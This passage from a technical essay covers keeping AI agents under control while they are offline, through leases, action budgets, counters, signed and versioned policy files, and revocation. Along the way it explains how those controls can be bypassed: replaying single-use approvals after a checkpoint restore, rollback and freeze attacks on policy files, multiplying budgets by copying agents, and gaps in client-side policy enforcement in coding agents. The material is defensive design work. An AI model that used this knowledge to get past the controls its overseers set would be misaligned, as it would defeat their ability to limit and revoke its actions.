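The sales figures provide little evidence because they mostly follow from the scenario's settings. The agent made 50 unauthorised operations under the budget because the budget was 50, and 6,000 under the lease because 100 × 60 is 6,000. Nothing in the scenario was random, so all ten runs gave the same result. Parakhin reports that every prediction matched exactly, but the prediction for checks on use assumes a network delay of one tick. With the scenario's delay of five ticks, the formula gives 2,800.

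In the anomaly scenario, the budget's apparent 184-fold advantage over the lease depends on when Parakhin stopped the simulation. Each run lasted only 300 ticks, so the 3,000-tick lease could never expire, and the lease's figure of 2,950.8 unauthorised operations covers only that period. If the simulation had run until the lease expired, the agent would have made about 35,000. A 60-tick lease would have limited it to at most 720.

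The 16.0 also depends on when the revocation comes. At the scenario's settings, the agent would have used about 84 of its 100 operations by then, leaving 16. If it had just renewed its budget, it could have performed 100.

The payment scenario is a fairer comparison because the agents are slow and the lease is short. There, the budget let through slightly more operations than the lease, and the budget's results varied most from run to run.

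Budgets also slow an agent down more than Parakhin's estimate suggests. Parakhin puts the overhead of a 50-operation budget at 2%, because one operation in 50 requires a renewal, but this counts operations rather than time. If a renewal takes one tick, as Parakhin assumes, the sales agent would work for half a tick and then wait for a whole one, losing two-thirds of its speed. To lose only 2% of its time, it would need a budget of 4,900, which is not much better than the lease. A better solution is to request each budget before the previous one runs out. With budgets of 100, the agent could then work without pausing and would never hold more than 200 unused operations.

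### Why a budget also needs a time limit

A budget of 50 actions lasts the maintenance agent 25 minutes if it acts every 30 seconds. If it uses the switch only once a week, the same budget lasts almost a year, and someone who steals the tablet in the eleventh month can still use what is left. A credential with both limits allows at most

min(n, v × TTL)

unauthorised actions. The budget is the tighter limit for a fast agent, and the expiry date is the tighter one for a slow agent.

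An expiry date also makes the counting easier. The verifier has to keep a record of how much of each budget an agent has spent, or the agent could present the same credential again. If the credential has an expiry date, the verifier can delete that record after the date passes instead of keeping it forever.

Like a lease, a budget stops legitimate work when the agent can't renew it. The maintenance agent needs 960 actions to work through an eight-hour absence. At the agent's normal speed, a budget of 960 allows as many unauthorised actions as an eight-hour lease. If a thief sent a command every second, the budget would stop them after 960 commands, while a lease alone would allow 28,800. But budgets are most useful for actions that the agent rarely needs for legitimate work.

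Suppose, for example, that a day's jobs never need more than six switch operations, so the agent is limited to six. The earlier estimate of $1,000,000 of damage an hour, at 120 actions an hour, is about $8,300 per action, so six bad operations would cost about $50,000. With a 1 in 1,250 chance of a justified revocation during an eight-hour absence, the average loss is at most $40. The best time limit on its own lost $1,400 on average, mostly because it stopped honest work.

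This calculation assumes that damage grows with the number of operations. If one wrong operation could cost $1 million, a budget of six would allow $6 million of damage. Parakhin acknowledges that a budget limits the number of unauthorised operations but not their effects, and that an attacker could choose the most harmful ones. A company that isn't sure how the damage would grow should therefore keep the one-hour limit as well.

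### How payment cards limit offline spending

Payment cards that use EMV, the standard for chip cards, are an established example of combined limits. The bank that issued the card is the authority, and the shop's terminal is the verifier. When the terminal is offline, the bank can't warn it that the card is stolen, so the terminal and the card's chip have to limit the loss themselves.

EMVCo's *EMV v4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) describes three checks a terminal can make. The simplest is a *floor limit*, and the terminal should ask the bank about any payment of that amount or more. A thief could get around this by splitting a large purchase into small ones, so the terminal may keep a log and add the card's previous payment to the new one. The bank can also set a limit. According to EMV Connection's *Merchant Processing during Communication Disruption* (2016), a payment may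 go through offline if it is below both limits.

The terminal also picks some smaller payments at random and sends them to the bank, with larger payments more likely to be picked. For example, the chance might be 10% for payments up to $20 and rise steadily to 50% just below a floor limit of $100, so a $60 payment would have a 30% chance. A thief who stays under the floor limit can't be sure of avoiding the bank, at least in a shop with a working connection.

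The last check counts payments. The chip has a counter that goes up with every transaction, and it stores the counter's value at the last online payment. The difference is the number of transactions since the card last contacted the bank, and it resets after a successful online payment. The bank sets two limits on this difference. Above the lower limit, the terminal should go online if it can. If it can't, it may still accept payments until the difference passes the upper limit, when the bank may want it to refuse them. For example, if the limits are 5 and 10, the counter is at 112 and the last online payment was number 105, the difference is 7. A connected terminal would then contact the bank, and an offline one could accept the payment.

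Cards can limit value in the same way. *Credit card details help* lists a counter for the total amount a card has spent offline.

Both the terminal and the chip must allow a payment to be approved offline. If the terminal proposes offline approval, the chip can still decline the payment or request online authorization. The terminal has its own rules because a criminal could make a card whose settings never require contact with the bank. A switch controller should likewise enforce its own maximum budget for any credential, in case someone tricks the operations desk into signing one with a budget of a million.

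Two Nordic countries have recently decided how much offline spending to allow in an emergency. Since 1 July 2026, Swedish shoppers can buy essential goods by card during network failures lasting up to seven days, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. They must use the physical card and enter its PIN. The Riksbank's memo *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* describes an agreement under which card issuers set the limit high enough for a week of essential goods. Issuers have to update or replace older cards with lower limits. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026) gives a limit of 50,000 krónur per card.

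Both central banks started from what an honest user needs, and a company can set its agents' budgets the same way. But the bank loses only money on a stolen card, and no more than the value limit. A switch operation has no price that the controller can read, so the company has to limit how many operations an agent can perform and which switches it can operate.

Offline payments also show the risk of keeping some rules only on a central server. In *More is Less*, Pavlides, Clee and colleagues (2025) found that some security checks ran only on the payment networks' systems. Offline terminals therefore accepted some fraudulent payments that the bank rejected after the terminals reconnected, possibly days later. Before relying on an isolated controller, the company should list every check that its server normally makes and decide which ones the controller must make itself.

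### Who keeps the count?

A signed credential can't record how often an agent has used it, because any change would break the signature. Something else has to keep the count. In Parakhin's simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining operations and asks for renewal when they run out. A compromised agent could skip both steps, so the verifier or tamper-resistant hardware should keep the count.

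If several verifiers are isolated from one another, each may allow the full limit. Suppose a site has five controllers and the agent's credential allows six operations. Each controller counts only the operations it handles, so the agent can perform 30. Offline payment terminals have a similar gap. PayPal's *What are Offline payments?* gives a limit of $1,000 per payment and $10,000 in total for each device, so a shop with five devices could accept $50,000 before it reconnects.

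Copying an agent can also multiply its budget. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full permission, together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang propose dividing whatever is left between the successors, so if the original has spent 25 units, they share the remaining 75.

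The operations desk can do the same for controllers by naming one controller in each credential. For example, it could allow the agent two operations at each of three controllers. A thief could then perform at most six operations in total, but an honest agent that needed four at one controller would be stopped after two, even if it had unused operations at the others.

A payment card avoids this problem because the same chip is used at every shop and keeps a single count. The tablet could have a secure chip that signs each switch command and stops after six. The agent could then use its budget at any controller. But all the controllers would depend on that chip, and a thief who broke it open would be limited only by the expiry date.

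### Can an isolated controller know the time?

Counting actions avoids the problem of clock drift. At Deochake's estimate of 1.7 seconds a day, an uncorrected controller clock could fall 21 minutes behind in two years. A one-hour lease would then last 81 minutes, and the maintenance agent could issue 41 extra commands at its usual speed.

A power cut can cause a much larger clock error. If the clock restarts at a date years in the past, expired credentials appear to be still valid. A controller that also checked start dates would reject them, but it would reject valid credentials too, because they would all seem to start in the future.

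A device with a network connection can get the time from a server, but it has to know that the answer is genuine. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol in which the device sends a random number, and the server returns the time, its margin of error in seconds and a signature that also covers the random number. As in Deochake's heartbeat checks, the random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The device can also ask several servers in turn, including part of each answer in the next request. If their times conflict, the linked answers prove that at least one server was wrong.

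The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol in March 2026. McDonald (2026), in *Document Action*, describes it as accurate to about 10 seconds, which is good enough for checking certificates and setting a clock after a restart. A 10-second error hardly matters to a one-hour lease.

Roughtime can't help in the basement, where the tablet has no connection to a time server. The controller could instead use the agent's credentials to correct a slow clock. If the desk signed a credential at 08:00, it must now be 08:00 or later, so a controller whose clock shows 07:40 can move it forward. With an honest visit every week, a slow clock would never be more than about 12 seconds behind, plus the time between signing the credential and using it. A thief can withhold newer credentials but can't move the clock back. The method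 doesn't correct a fast clock, but that only makes leases end early.

This makes the accuracy of the desk's clock more important. If the desk signed a credential while its clock was a year ahead, the controller would move its own clock forward a year and then refuse every correctly dated credential until a technician reset it.

### Counters that only go up

The controller also has to protect its count. If it keeps the count in an ordinary file, anyone who can restore an old copy of that file gets the spent operations back. Restoring an old policy file exploits the same weakness. To detect an old count file, the controller can compare it with a *monotonic counter*, a hardware counter that can only go up, and refuse to operate if the file is out of date.

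EMVCo's specification has a simple version of this check. If a card's transaction counter is not higher than its value at the last online payment, the terminal treats the card as having exceeded both offline limits.

The controller should also increase the counter before it moves the switch. If it moved the switch first, someone could cut the power at the right moment and get an operation without it being counted, and could do this repeatedly. When the counter goes first, a power cut can make an honest agent lose one operation from its budget, but that is a better error than allowing uncounted operations.

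A replacement controller starts with an empty record, so it needs a new identity. If it kept the old one, a thief could present a credential that names the old controller and use the credential's full budget again.

### Restoring an old copy of an agent

Many agent systems save copies of an agent's state, called checkpoints, so that the agent can go back and try again after an error. The restored agent has no memory of what it did after the checkpoint, so it may still hold a single-use approval it has already used, or repeat a payment that has already gone through.

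In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent repeated a payment after each of ten restorations, but made no duplicates in ten runs without a restoration. Banks normally detect a repeated payment by its reference number, but the language model generated a new number each time, so the bank treated the repeat as a new payment.

They also tried to reuse single-use approvals, and both attempts succeeded when the approval service checked only the signature. When the service kept its own record of used approvals, it refused every attempt. These tests are very small, but the explanation is clear enough that more runs would probably give the same result.

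Even if the record of what agents have spent is kept on a server, restoring an old copy of the server can still erase recent spending from it. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored an old copy of the database. Restoring a server should therefore leave the agents' spending record unchanged.

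Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and store memories, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. It warns that restoring an agent can also bring back a permission that the authority has revoked.

Zhu and Wang give each restored agent a new identity and only the unspent part of its budget. In their test, an agent used 90 of its 100 tokens, and its successor could use only the last 10. This requires a ledger outside the agent, and their system refuses an action when it can't read the current ledger. If the maintenance agent's ledger were at the operations desk, the agent would lose access to the switch as soon as it went out of range. So the controller needs to keep the part of the ledger that covers its switch.

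### Budgets for the maintenance agent

Companies that accept offline payments already combine several limits. Vori's *How to finalize terminal setup for offline payments* gives the default settings for its shop terminals as 100 stored transactions, a $500 purchase limit and 48 hours. The maintenance agent could have a similar combination for each permission:

| Permission | Time | Actions | Value | Where the limit applies |
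|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 hour | 3 shutdowns, each with one restart | None | Controller |
| Work orders | 12 hours | 100 orders | $10,000 of parts in total | Company's server |
| Equipment records | 12 hours | Only the records for that day's sites | None | Operations desk, before the tablet leaves |

The controller should reserve a restart for every shutdown it accepts, so that neither the budget nor the hour can run out while a pump is off. Three shutdowns and three restarts make six operations, compared with 120 under the one-hour lease alone.

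The server can't easily determine when the agent wrote each order, and the work-order budget partly makes up for this. The server can count the orders that arrive after an absence and add up the cost of their parts. If the orders exceed the budget, it can hold the excess for a person to check, so an unusually busy day delays some orders but loses none. The server should also compare the equipment and task in each order, because a restored agent might submit the same order under a new number.

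Counting the records that the agent reads would give little protection, because the tablet's software would keep the count and a thief could bypass that software. Revocation can't take back information either, as Parakhin points out, because an agent that has read 50 records still knows what they contain. The desk can instead load only the records that the day's jobs need. If the company has 20,000 records and the tablet carries 300, a thief can read at most 300, whatever happens to the tablet's clock or software.

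The desk should also check the tablet before issuing any of these budgets. The payment company Adyen does this when a shop uses a phone as its terminal. The phone can accept offline payments for 24 hours, but only if it passed a security check before it lost its connection. A similar check would stop the desk from giving a budget to a tablet that someone had already tampered with, though it couldn't detect later tampering in the basement.

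## How do policy changes reach devices that are often offline?

Unlike a credential, which expires when its time or action budget runs out, the tablet's policy has no expiry. It is a file of rules that the tablet's software applies until a newer version replaces it. To change the rules, the operations desk has to get a new file onto the tablet, which may be offline in a basement until the evening.

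### What an old policy can do

Suppose the desk issues policy 42 at 09:00, withdrawing the agent's access to the records of a customer who has cancelled a contract. The tablet still has policy 41, so the agent goes on reading those records until the tablet receives the new policy or the permission expires.

Policy 42 might instead contain a safety fix, such as a rule to wait ten minutes before restarting a certain pump because restarting it sooner burns it out. Nobody wants to revoke the agent's switch permission, so the desk keeps renewing it. An agent with the old policy can then restart the pump too early using a valid credential. To prevent this, the desk should renew the switch credential only for a tablet that has installed the current policy. With a one-hour lease on the switch, an agent could operate it under the old rules for about an hour at most.

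Running different policy versions across a fleet can also be dangerous, even if each version is safe when every device uses it. Suppose that under policy 41, an agent closes its work order when a pump is safe to restart. Under policy 42, it closes the order when it leaves the site, and records the pump's condition elsewhere. An agent still on policy 41 may then treat an order closed under policy 42 as clearance to restart a pump that somebody is still repairing.

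Mixed versions also make an accident harder to investigate. *Agentic Configuration Management* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps no history of its configuration files. After an incident, staff have to use version-control records, logs and memory to work out which settings applied. The maintenance agent's software can avoid this by writing the policy number into every log entry and work order.

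### Why the order of changes matters

Even servers with a permanent connection can apply permission changes in the wrong order. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that decides who may open what in Google services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The system keeps copies of its permission records in data centres around the world, and some copies can be slightly behind others. This delay can cause an ordering error that the paper calls the "new enemy" problem.

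In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If a server has the new material but checks Bob's request against the old access list, Bob can read what Charlie wrote after Alice removed him. Applying an old permission to new content is more serious than a short delay in removing Bob's access to the earlier text, which would do little harm because he could already see it.

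Zanzibar prevents this with a timestamped token called a *zookie*. When Charlie saves the new material, the document service gets a zookie from Zanzibar and stores it with that version. The service sends the zookie back when it checks whether Bob may read that version, and Zanzibar must use permission records at least as recent as the token's timestamp. This works because Google's clocks are accurate enough that a later change always gets a later timestamp. A server can still use slightly old records if they are at least as recent as the zookie, so it can answer most requests without contacting a distant data centre.

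The desk can use the same idea by attaching a minimum policy number to each new equipment record. A tablet with policy 41 would refuse to open a record that requires policy 42. Unlike Google's server, the tablet can't fetch newer permission data while it is in the basement, so the agent has to wait.

This doesn't protect records the tablet had before the change. It also depends on the tablet's software, which a thief may have altered. The desk could encrypt new sensitive records with a key that it sends only with policy 42, so that a thief who kept the tablet on policy 41 couldn't read them.

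### Signed, numbered and expiring files

If the desk signs each policy, a thief can't forge one. But an older policy, such as policy 38, also has a genuine signature and may allow something the desk has since forbidden. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker gives the device an old file. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps giving the device the file it already has, so it never receives a newer one.

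Makers of software updates have the same problem. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a design that became The Update Framework (TUF). The design divides signing among four roles to limit the damage a thief can do with one stolen key.

| Role | What it signs | Where its key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline, with several people needed to sign |
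| Targets | The size and hash of each approved file | Offline or closely guarded |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | On a server or offline |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot's version, with an early expiry date | On a server, which signs automatically |

A tablet that used TUF would first fetch the timestamp file. It would check the file's signature and expiry date, and check that the version number was no lower than the last one it had accepted. The timestamp file would identify the current snapshot, and the snapshot would identify the current targets list. The tablet would check both in a similar way, then download the policy and compare its hash with the one in the targets list.

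The version numbers prevent a rollback. If the tablet has already accepted the files for policy 41, it rejects the files for policy 38, even though their signatures are valid. The tablet must protect the stored version number, for example with a monotonic counter.

The snapshot prevents a less obvious attack, in which someone mixes old and new lists. Suppose the company publishes its switch rules and its record-access rules in separate lists. An attacker might combine today's switch rules with last month's record-access rules, a pair that the desk never approved. The snapshot records the version of every list, so the tablet would detect the mismatch.

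The expiry date limits how long a freeze can last. If the timestamp file lasts 24 hours, an attacker can keep presenting it for up to a day after the desk issues policy 42, until the tablet detects that it has expired. Blocking the network completely gives the attacker no more time. Someone who steals the timestamp key can prolong a freeze by signing new dates, but can't approve a policy, because that requires the targets key.

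As with leases, a shorter lifetime reduces staleness but makes honest devices fail sooner when they are offline. A device with a 24-hour timestamp file can keep working through an eight-hour absence, but a one-hour file would expire during almost every visit to a basement.

TUF also handles devices that have been offline for a long time. While a tablet sits in a drawer for two years, the company may replace its root keys several times. Both the old and new root keys must sign each new root file, so the tablet can fetch the missing files in order and check each against the one before. The intermediate files may have expired, but the last one must still be current.

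Because tablets reject lower version numbers, the desk can't undo a faulty policy 42 by telling them to go back to policy 41. It has to publish the old rules again as policy 43. A numbering mistake can also lock out later updates. If somebody signed a snapshot numbered 1,000,000, tablets that accepted it would refuse the next correctly numbered one. TUF's root role can fix this by replacing the affected role's keys, after which devices discard the version numbers they had stored for that role.

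### What cars need

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, which control parts such as the brakes and the engine. Some have little storage and no reliable clock, and many can get updates only through another computer in the car. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute adapted TUF to these conditions and called the result Uptane.

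Uptane uses two sources of signed files. The *image repository* lists all the software the manufacturer has approved, and people sign its most important files with offline keys. The *director repository* selects which software each computer in a particular car should install. It has to do this automatically, so its keys are on a server. A computer that runs the full set of checks installs software only if both repositories list the same file.

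An intruder who takes over the director could assign the wrong approved software to a car, but couldn't make a computer that performs all the checks accept new malicious software. The weakest computers check only the director's signature and rely on a more capable computer in the car to do the other checks.

Like TUF, Uptane uses version numbers to stop rollbacks and expiry dates to stop freezes. A computer without a reliable clock needs a trusted source of time to detect that a file has expired, so Uptane's original design included a time server that worked much like Roughtime.

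Each computer in the car also signs a statement of its current software, which the car sends to the director. If the director keeps assigning an update and the statements never change, the manufacturer can see that something is wrong, but it can't necessarily tell whether the car is in a garage without a signal or under attack.

The tablet resembles a car's main computer, and the switch controller resembles one of the smaller computers behind it. The company could approve policies with a key kept offline and let the operations desk's server choose which approved policy goes to each tablet. An intruder on that server then couldn't write a policy that gave every agent access to every switch.

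The disadvantage is that if the desk needs a new restriction at night, it may have to wait while somebody fetches the offline key, as Mozilla's engineer did during the add-on outage. The company can prepare by approving a restrictive policy in advance, such as one that lets agents read records but not operate switches. The server could then assign that policy within minutes without the offline key.

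### When the file expires

In TUF and Uptane, an expired file stops the update, and the device keeps running the software it already has. For example, a car that finds an expired timestamp file while driving should reject the files and report the problem without switching off its engine.

The system also needs a rule for what happens when a policy expires. An expired permission should normally end, but ending a restriction can let the agent do more. Suppose the agent's built-in settings allow it to delete records and the policy forbids this. If the software discards the policy when it expires, the agent can delete records again while it is cut off from the central authority.

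The tablet should therefore switch to a more restrictive policy when the current one expires. For the maintenance agent, the full policy could expire 12 hours after the last contact, as its permission to read records does. After that, a small policy built into the software would allow the agent to take only the steps of its safe state.

Software should also distinguish a missing policy from a damaged one. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a coding agent that runs with the user's settings if its policy file doesn't exist. If the file exists but contains invalid data, the agent switches to a restrictive configuration and shows an error banner. This protects a company from its own typing mistakes, but a device that never received the file has no central restrictions. A company that expects every tablet to have a policy should treat a missing one as a fault too.

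### Policy delivery in two coding agents

Claude Code and Codex both let a company set rules centrally for the coding agents on its employees' machines. Both normally use a model on the provider's servers, so neither can do much harm on a laptop with no connection. The difficult case is when the program can still reach the model but can't fetch the company's policy.

Claude Code tries to fetch its policy every hour. If a fetch fails, it normally keeps its last copy, however old. If the machine has never received the policy, Claude Code by default starts without it and displays a warning. Anthropic warns that even on a working network, a first session can open a moment before the restrictions arrive.

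Most ordinary restrictions in the cached policy apply immediately, but some values don't take effect until Anthropic's server has confirmed them for the current session. These include network proxies, login credentials and the address to which the program sends its requests, because a wrong value could redirect or intercept the request that confirms the policy. An old copy also can't turn off a built-in guard before the server has confirmed the change.

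Claude Code has an optional setting, *forceRemoteSettingsRefresh*, that stops it from starting without a fresh policy. Once a machine receives the setting, it stores it and applies it to later startups. To cover the first startup as well, the company can install the setting through its device-management system. With the setting on, an outage of Anthropic's server or a fault in the company's own network prevents developers from starting the program. The setting doesn't make the hourly checks strict in the same way, so a session that is already running continues if one fails.

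Anthropic can also require Claude Code on some business accounts to have the organisation's settings, or a recent cached copy, before it starts a session. This is a compromise between accepting a cached copy of any age and requiring a new one every time.

Anthropic calls the centrally delivered policy "a client-side control, not a security boundary". For stronger protection, it recommends that companies install the policy through device management, so the operating system can stop users from changing it. If the machine itself is compromised, neither method replaces a verifier on another machine.

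Codex keeps a cached copy of the policy with an expiry time. The file also contains the user's identity, the time the copy was made, and a cryptographic code that reveals changes. According to *Commit graph*, which records changes to the program, Codex ignores the copy and fetches a new one if the code doesn't match, the copy belongs to another user, it has expired, or the program can't read the policy in it. In March 2026, a copy lasted 30 minutes, and Codex tried to refresh it every five.

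OpenAI's materials conflicted on what happens when Codex has no valid copy of the policy and can't fetch one. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* described the policy as applied on a "best-effort" basis, with Codex continuing without it. But since at least March, comments in the program's code had stated that, for Business and Enterprise accounts, Codex would fail to load its configuration rather than continue without the policy. An earlier version had continued without the policy, and its comments mentioned a plan to become stricter.

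Codex now appears to refuse to start if it can't fetch the policy and has no valid copy. Vaughan described this behaviour in August 2026, citing a newer version of OpenAI's documentation. This matches the code, so the June documentation was probably describing the older version. The difference matters to a company because, under the older behaviour, an expired copy and a failed fetch would have removed all the restrictions that came from the server.

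| | Claude Code, by default | Codex, business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check for a new policy | Every hour | Every 5 minutes, as of March 2026 |
| Life of a cached copy | Until the next successful fetch | 30 minutes, as of March 2026 |
| Fetch fails, usable copy exists | Starts with the copy | Starts with the copy |
| Fetch fails, no usable copy | Starts without the central policy | Refuses to start |

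Suppose Claude Code and Codex both fetch their policies at 09:00, and the policy services then fail while the models keep working. At 09:05 the company forbids its agents to upload code to a certain site. A developer who starts either program at 09:20 gets the old policy. At 11:00 Claude Code still starts with the old policy by default, while Codex refuses to start. With the strict setting, Claude Code would have refused to start at both times.

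A new policy doesn't necessarily reach work already under way. Claude Code applies most changes to running sessions, but some wait for the next launch. Anthropic also lets a company block outdated versions from starting, but this doesn't end open sessions, and one left open for weeks can be out of date. In *Add cloud-managed config layer support*, OpenAI programmer joeflorencio-openai (2026) described Codex's delivery as "pull-based and snapshot-oriented". That change, which OpenAI adopted on 31 May, didn't add a way to push a new policy or reload it automatically. A Codex policy that expires after 30 minutes therefore limits new sessions more reliably than it limits a task that runs all day.

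Failing closed can also block legitimate use. In *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, a user reported that Codex's browser didn't work because it couldn't verify an administrator's policy. The user had a personal account and no such policy on the computer, and had tried several networks. This is one unconfirmed report, but a check that handles a nonexistent policy the same way as an undelivered one would produce this fault.

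### A list that did not arrive

Windows includes a blocklist of drivers it should refuse to load. A driver is a program that controls hardware and has deep access to the system, so attackers sometimes install an old, genuine driver with a known flaw and use it to take control. Because the driver's signature is valid, Windows would load it if it weren't on the blocklist.

Goodin's *How a Microsoft blunder opened millions of PCs to potent malware attacks* reported in October 2022 that many computers had a badly outdated list of blocked drivers, although Microsoft had said that Windows Update kept the list current. The security researcher Will Dormann tested a Windows 10 computer with the relevant protection turned on. Its copy of the list dated from 2019, and it loaded a driver that was on Microsoft's published list.

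These computers were online and receiving other updates. Microsoft had kept adding drivers to its master list, but it delivered new versions of the list only with full releases of Windows. Microsoft acknowledged the gap, published instructions for installing the list by hand, and fixed the update process in an update later that month.

No attacker had to block anything, and the computers gave their owners no warning. An expiry date on the list would have exposed the fault, since each computer would have detected that its copy was too old. Microsoft would also have found the fault by testing whether an ordinary computer refused the newest entry. The operations desk could run a similar test each week by adding a harmless dummy permission to the withdrawn list and checking that a few tablets refuse it.

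### An update that arrived everywhere at once

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. It frequently sends Falcon data files that describe new attack methods, and updates the program itself less often. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty data file. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

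CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the fault to a new type of data that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program had never tried to read a 21st value. The July file required a specific value there, and the program tried to read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was built on the wrong assumption that the program supplied 21 values.

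CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1% of the total. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been offline, but many of the crashed ones couldn't stay running long enough to fetch a correction. Somebody had to start each of those computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

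Many customers had chosen to run a slightly older version of Falcon so that any faults would show up on other customers' machines first. That choice applied to the program but not to its data files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. The company later began sending data files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

An agent's policy is a data file, and a bad rule in it could make the maintenance agent's software crash whenever it starts. The software then couldn't fetch the next policy. The tablet should therefore test a new policy before using it, and the part of the software that fetches policies should keep working even if the agent won't start.

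### Staged rollout or emergency withdrawal?

In a *staged rollout*, the central authority sends a new policy to a few devices, checks for problems, and then sends it to more. This limits the damage from a faulty policy, but most devices keep the old one for longer. If the new policy closes a dangerous gap, those devices remain exposed during the delay.

Suppose the company has 1,000 connected tablets, and one new policy in 100 has a fault that stops every tablet receiving it for a working day, at a cost of $1,600 per tablet. Sending each policy to all the tablets at once would cost an average of $16,000 per policy. If the desk sends it to ten tablets first and notices the fault there, the average falls to $160.

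If 90 of the other tablets receive the policy after one hour and the remaining 900 after three, they spend a total of 90 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,790 extra hours on the old policy. Staging saves $15,840, so it is worthwhile if the old policy causes less than about $5.70 of expected damage per tablet per hour.

Suppose the old policy can lead to a $1 million accident. If that is likely to happen once in a million tablet-hours, the expected damage is $1 per tablet-hour, and the desk should send the new policy in stages. If it is likely once in 10,000 tablet-hours, the expected damage is $100 per tablet-hour, and the desk should send the new policy to everyone immediately. The result depends on guesses about rare events, but for a serious flaw, even large errors in those guesses would not change the decision.

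A random test group of ten tablets has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one tablet in 100. The first tablets to install a policy are usually those with the best connections, so they may not show what happens where the connection is poor, such as in a basement. The desk should include some tablets that are often offline in the test group. It should also count confirmed installations instead of hours since the release, because an hour without complaints is poor evidence if eight of the ten tablets were out of range.

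Tablets that reconnect after a long time offline need a separate test, because one may go straight from policy 38 to policy 42, a change that no tablet in regular contact has made. The desk can make this safer by sending complete policies instead of lists of changes, so that no tablet depends on a version it missed.

Both coding agents let administrators roll out a policy in stages. OpenAI lets them give different groups of users different rules, so one group can try a change first. With Claude Code, a company can deploy a different policy file to a test group, and Anthropic advises checking that a policy has taken effect on one machine before sending it to the rest.

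The desk can do most of the testing for an emergency withdrawal beforehand. It could give each dangerous permission an off switch in a fixed format and test every switch on each type of tablet at a quiet time. In an emergency it would change only one value, and the tablets' software would already have handled that exact change in testing. CrowdStrike's July file, by contrast, was the first to actually use the 21st field.

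Recovery from a faulty policy can conflict with revocation. A tablet that crashes under policy 42 should return to the last version that worked, policy 41, but that version may still grant a permission that the central authority has just withdrawn. If the tablet stores withdrawals separately from the rest of the policy, it can return to policy 41 without restoring the withdrawn permissions.

### Restrict now, grant later

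When a tablet receives a new policy but can't yet confirm with the desk that the policy is current, it can apply the restrictions at once and wait for confirmation before using any new permissions. Until then, the agent may do only what both the old and new policies allow.

Suppose policy 42 withdraws access to the north site and grants access to the south site. A technician's tablet gets it over short-range radio from a colleague's tablet while both are out of contact with the desk. The file has a valid signature and a higher number than policy 41, but the desk may already have replaced it with policy 43. The tablet should stop work at the north site immediately and wait for the desk's confirmation before starting at the south site, because wrongly applying a restriction delays work, while wrongly using a new permission may let the agent do something the desk has already forbidden.

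The coding agents follow parts of this rule. An administrator's command rules for Codex can forbid a command or require the user's approval for it, but can't allow one, and the strictest rule applies when rules conflict. For some Claude Code settings, a prohibition from any administrator's policy source applies even if a higher-ranking source doesn't include it. When Claude Code receives a policy with invalid entries, it applies the valid ones and gives certain invalid ones a stricter value. It asks for the user's approval before applying changes that would run commands or weaken its isolation from the rest of the computer, but not before applying many changes that only restrict it.

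Changes can be hard to sort into restrictions and grants. Removing the agent's permission to restart a pump is a restriction, but it could flood the site if the pump is off at the time. The desk may also replace one permission with another, such as when it moves the agent from an old record system to a new one. If the tablet applies only the removal, the agent has neither permission. The desk should mark these changes as a pair and say whether the old permission may continue until the new one starts. It can allow this overlap for reading records, but it should put the removal first when the old permission is dangerous.

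If agents accept restrictions easily, a saboteur could stop all of them by forging a withdrawal, so restrictions need signatures and version numbers as much as grants do. They also need testing, since the file CrowdStrike sent out to protect computers crashed them.

The rule is especially useful for the switch controller, which has no connection of its own. Any uncompromised tablet that is brought to the site can deliver the newest signed list of withdrawals, even if the list doesn't concern that tablet's job. The controller keeps the list with the highest number and refuses older ones. A thief can leave the new list off a stolen tablet, but can't stop another technician from bringing it. If a technician visits the site every day, a stolen credential stops working there at the next visit after the desk revokes it, even if it wasn't due to expire for weeks. If nobody but the thief visits for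 a month, only the expiry date and the action budget limit what the credential can do there.

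## What happens to sub-agents and tasks already under way?

Expiry dates, action budgets and lists of withdrawals restrict the requests an agent makes itself. But by the time the operations desk revokes its permissions, the agent may have started work that can continue without it. It may also have passed some of its permissions to another agent or task, which is called *delegation*.

Suppose the maintenance agent prepares for a pump repair before the tablet goes out of range at 08:00, and the desk revokes all its permissions at 08:30. Several things can carry on without it:

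| What remains | Example | Why it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | A purchasing agent on the company's server, looking for a pump seal | It has its own credential |
| Derived credential | A second credential that the agent obtained for a supplier's catalogue | The supplier checks only the second one |
| Queued message | A request to pay the supplier's deposit | The queue accepted it before 08:30 |
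| Scheduled job | An email of pump readings to a customer at 18:00 | The scheduler sends it without asking the agent |
| Reservation | A seal that the supplier holds until noon and then sells to the company | The supplier needs no further approval |

API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, calls revoking a single token the easy part, because someone who has taken over a session may already have used it to obtain other tokens.

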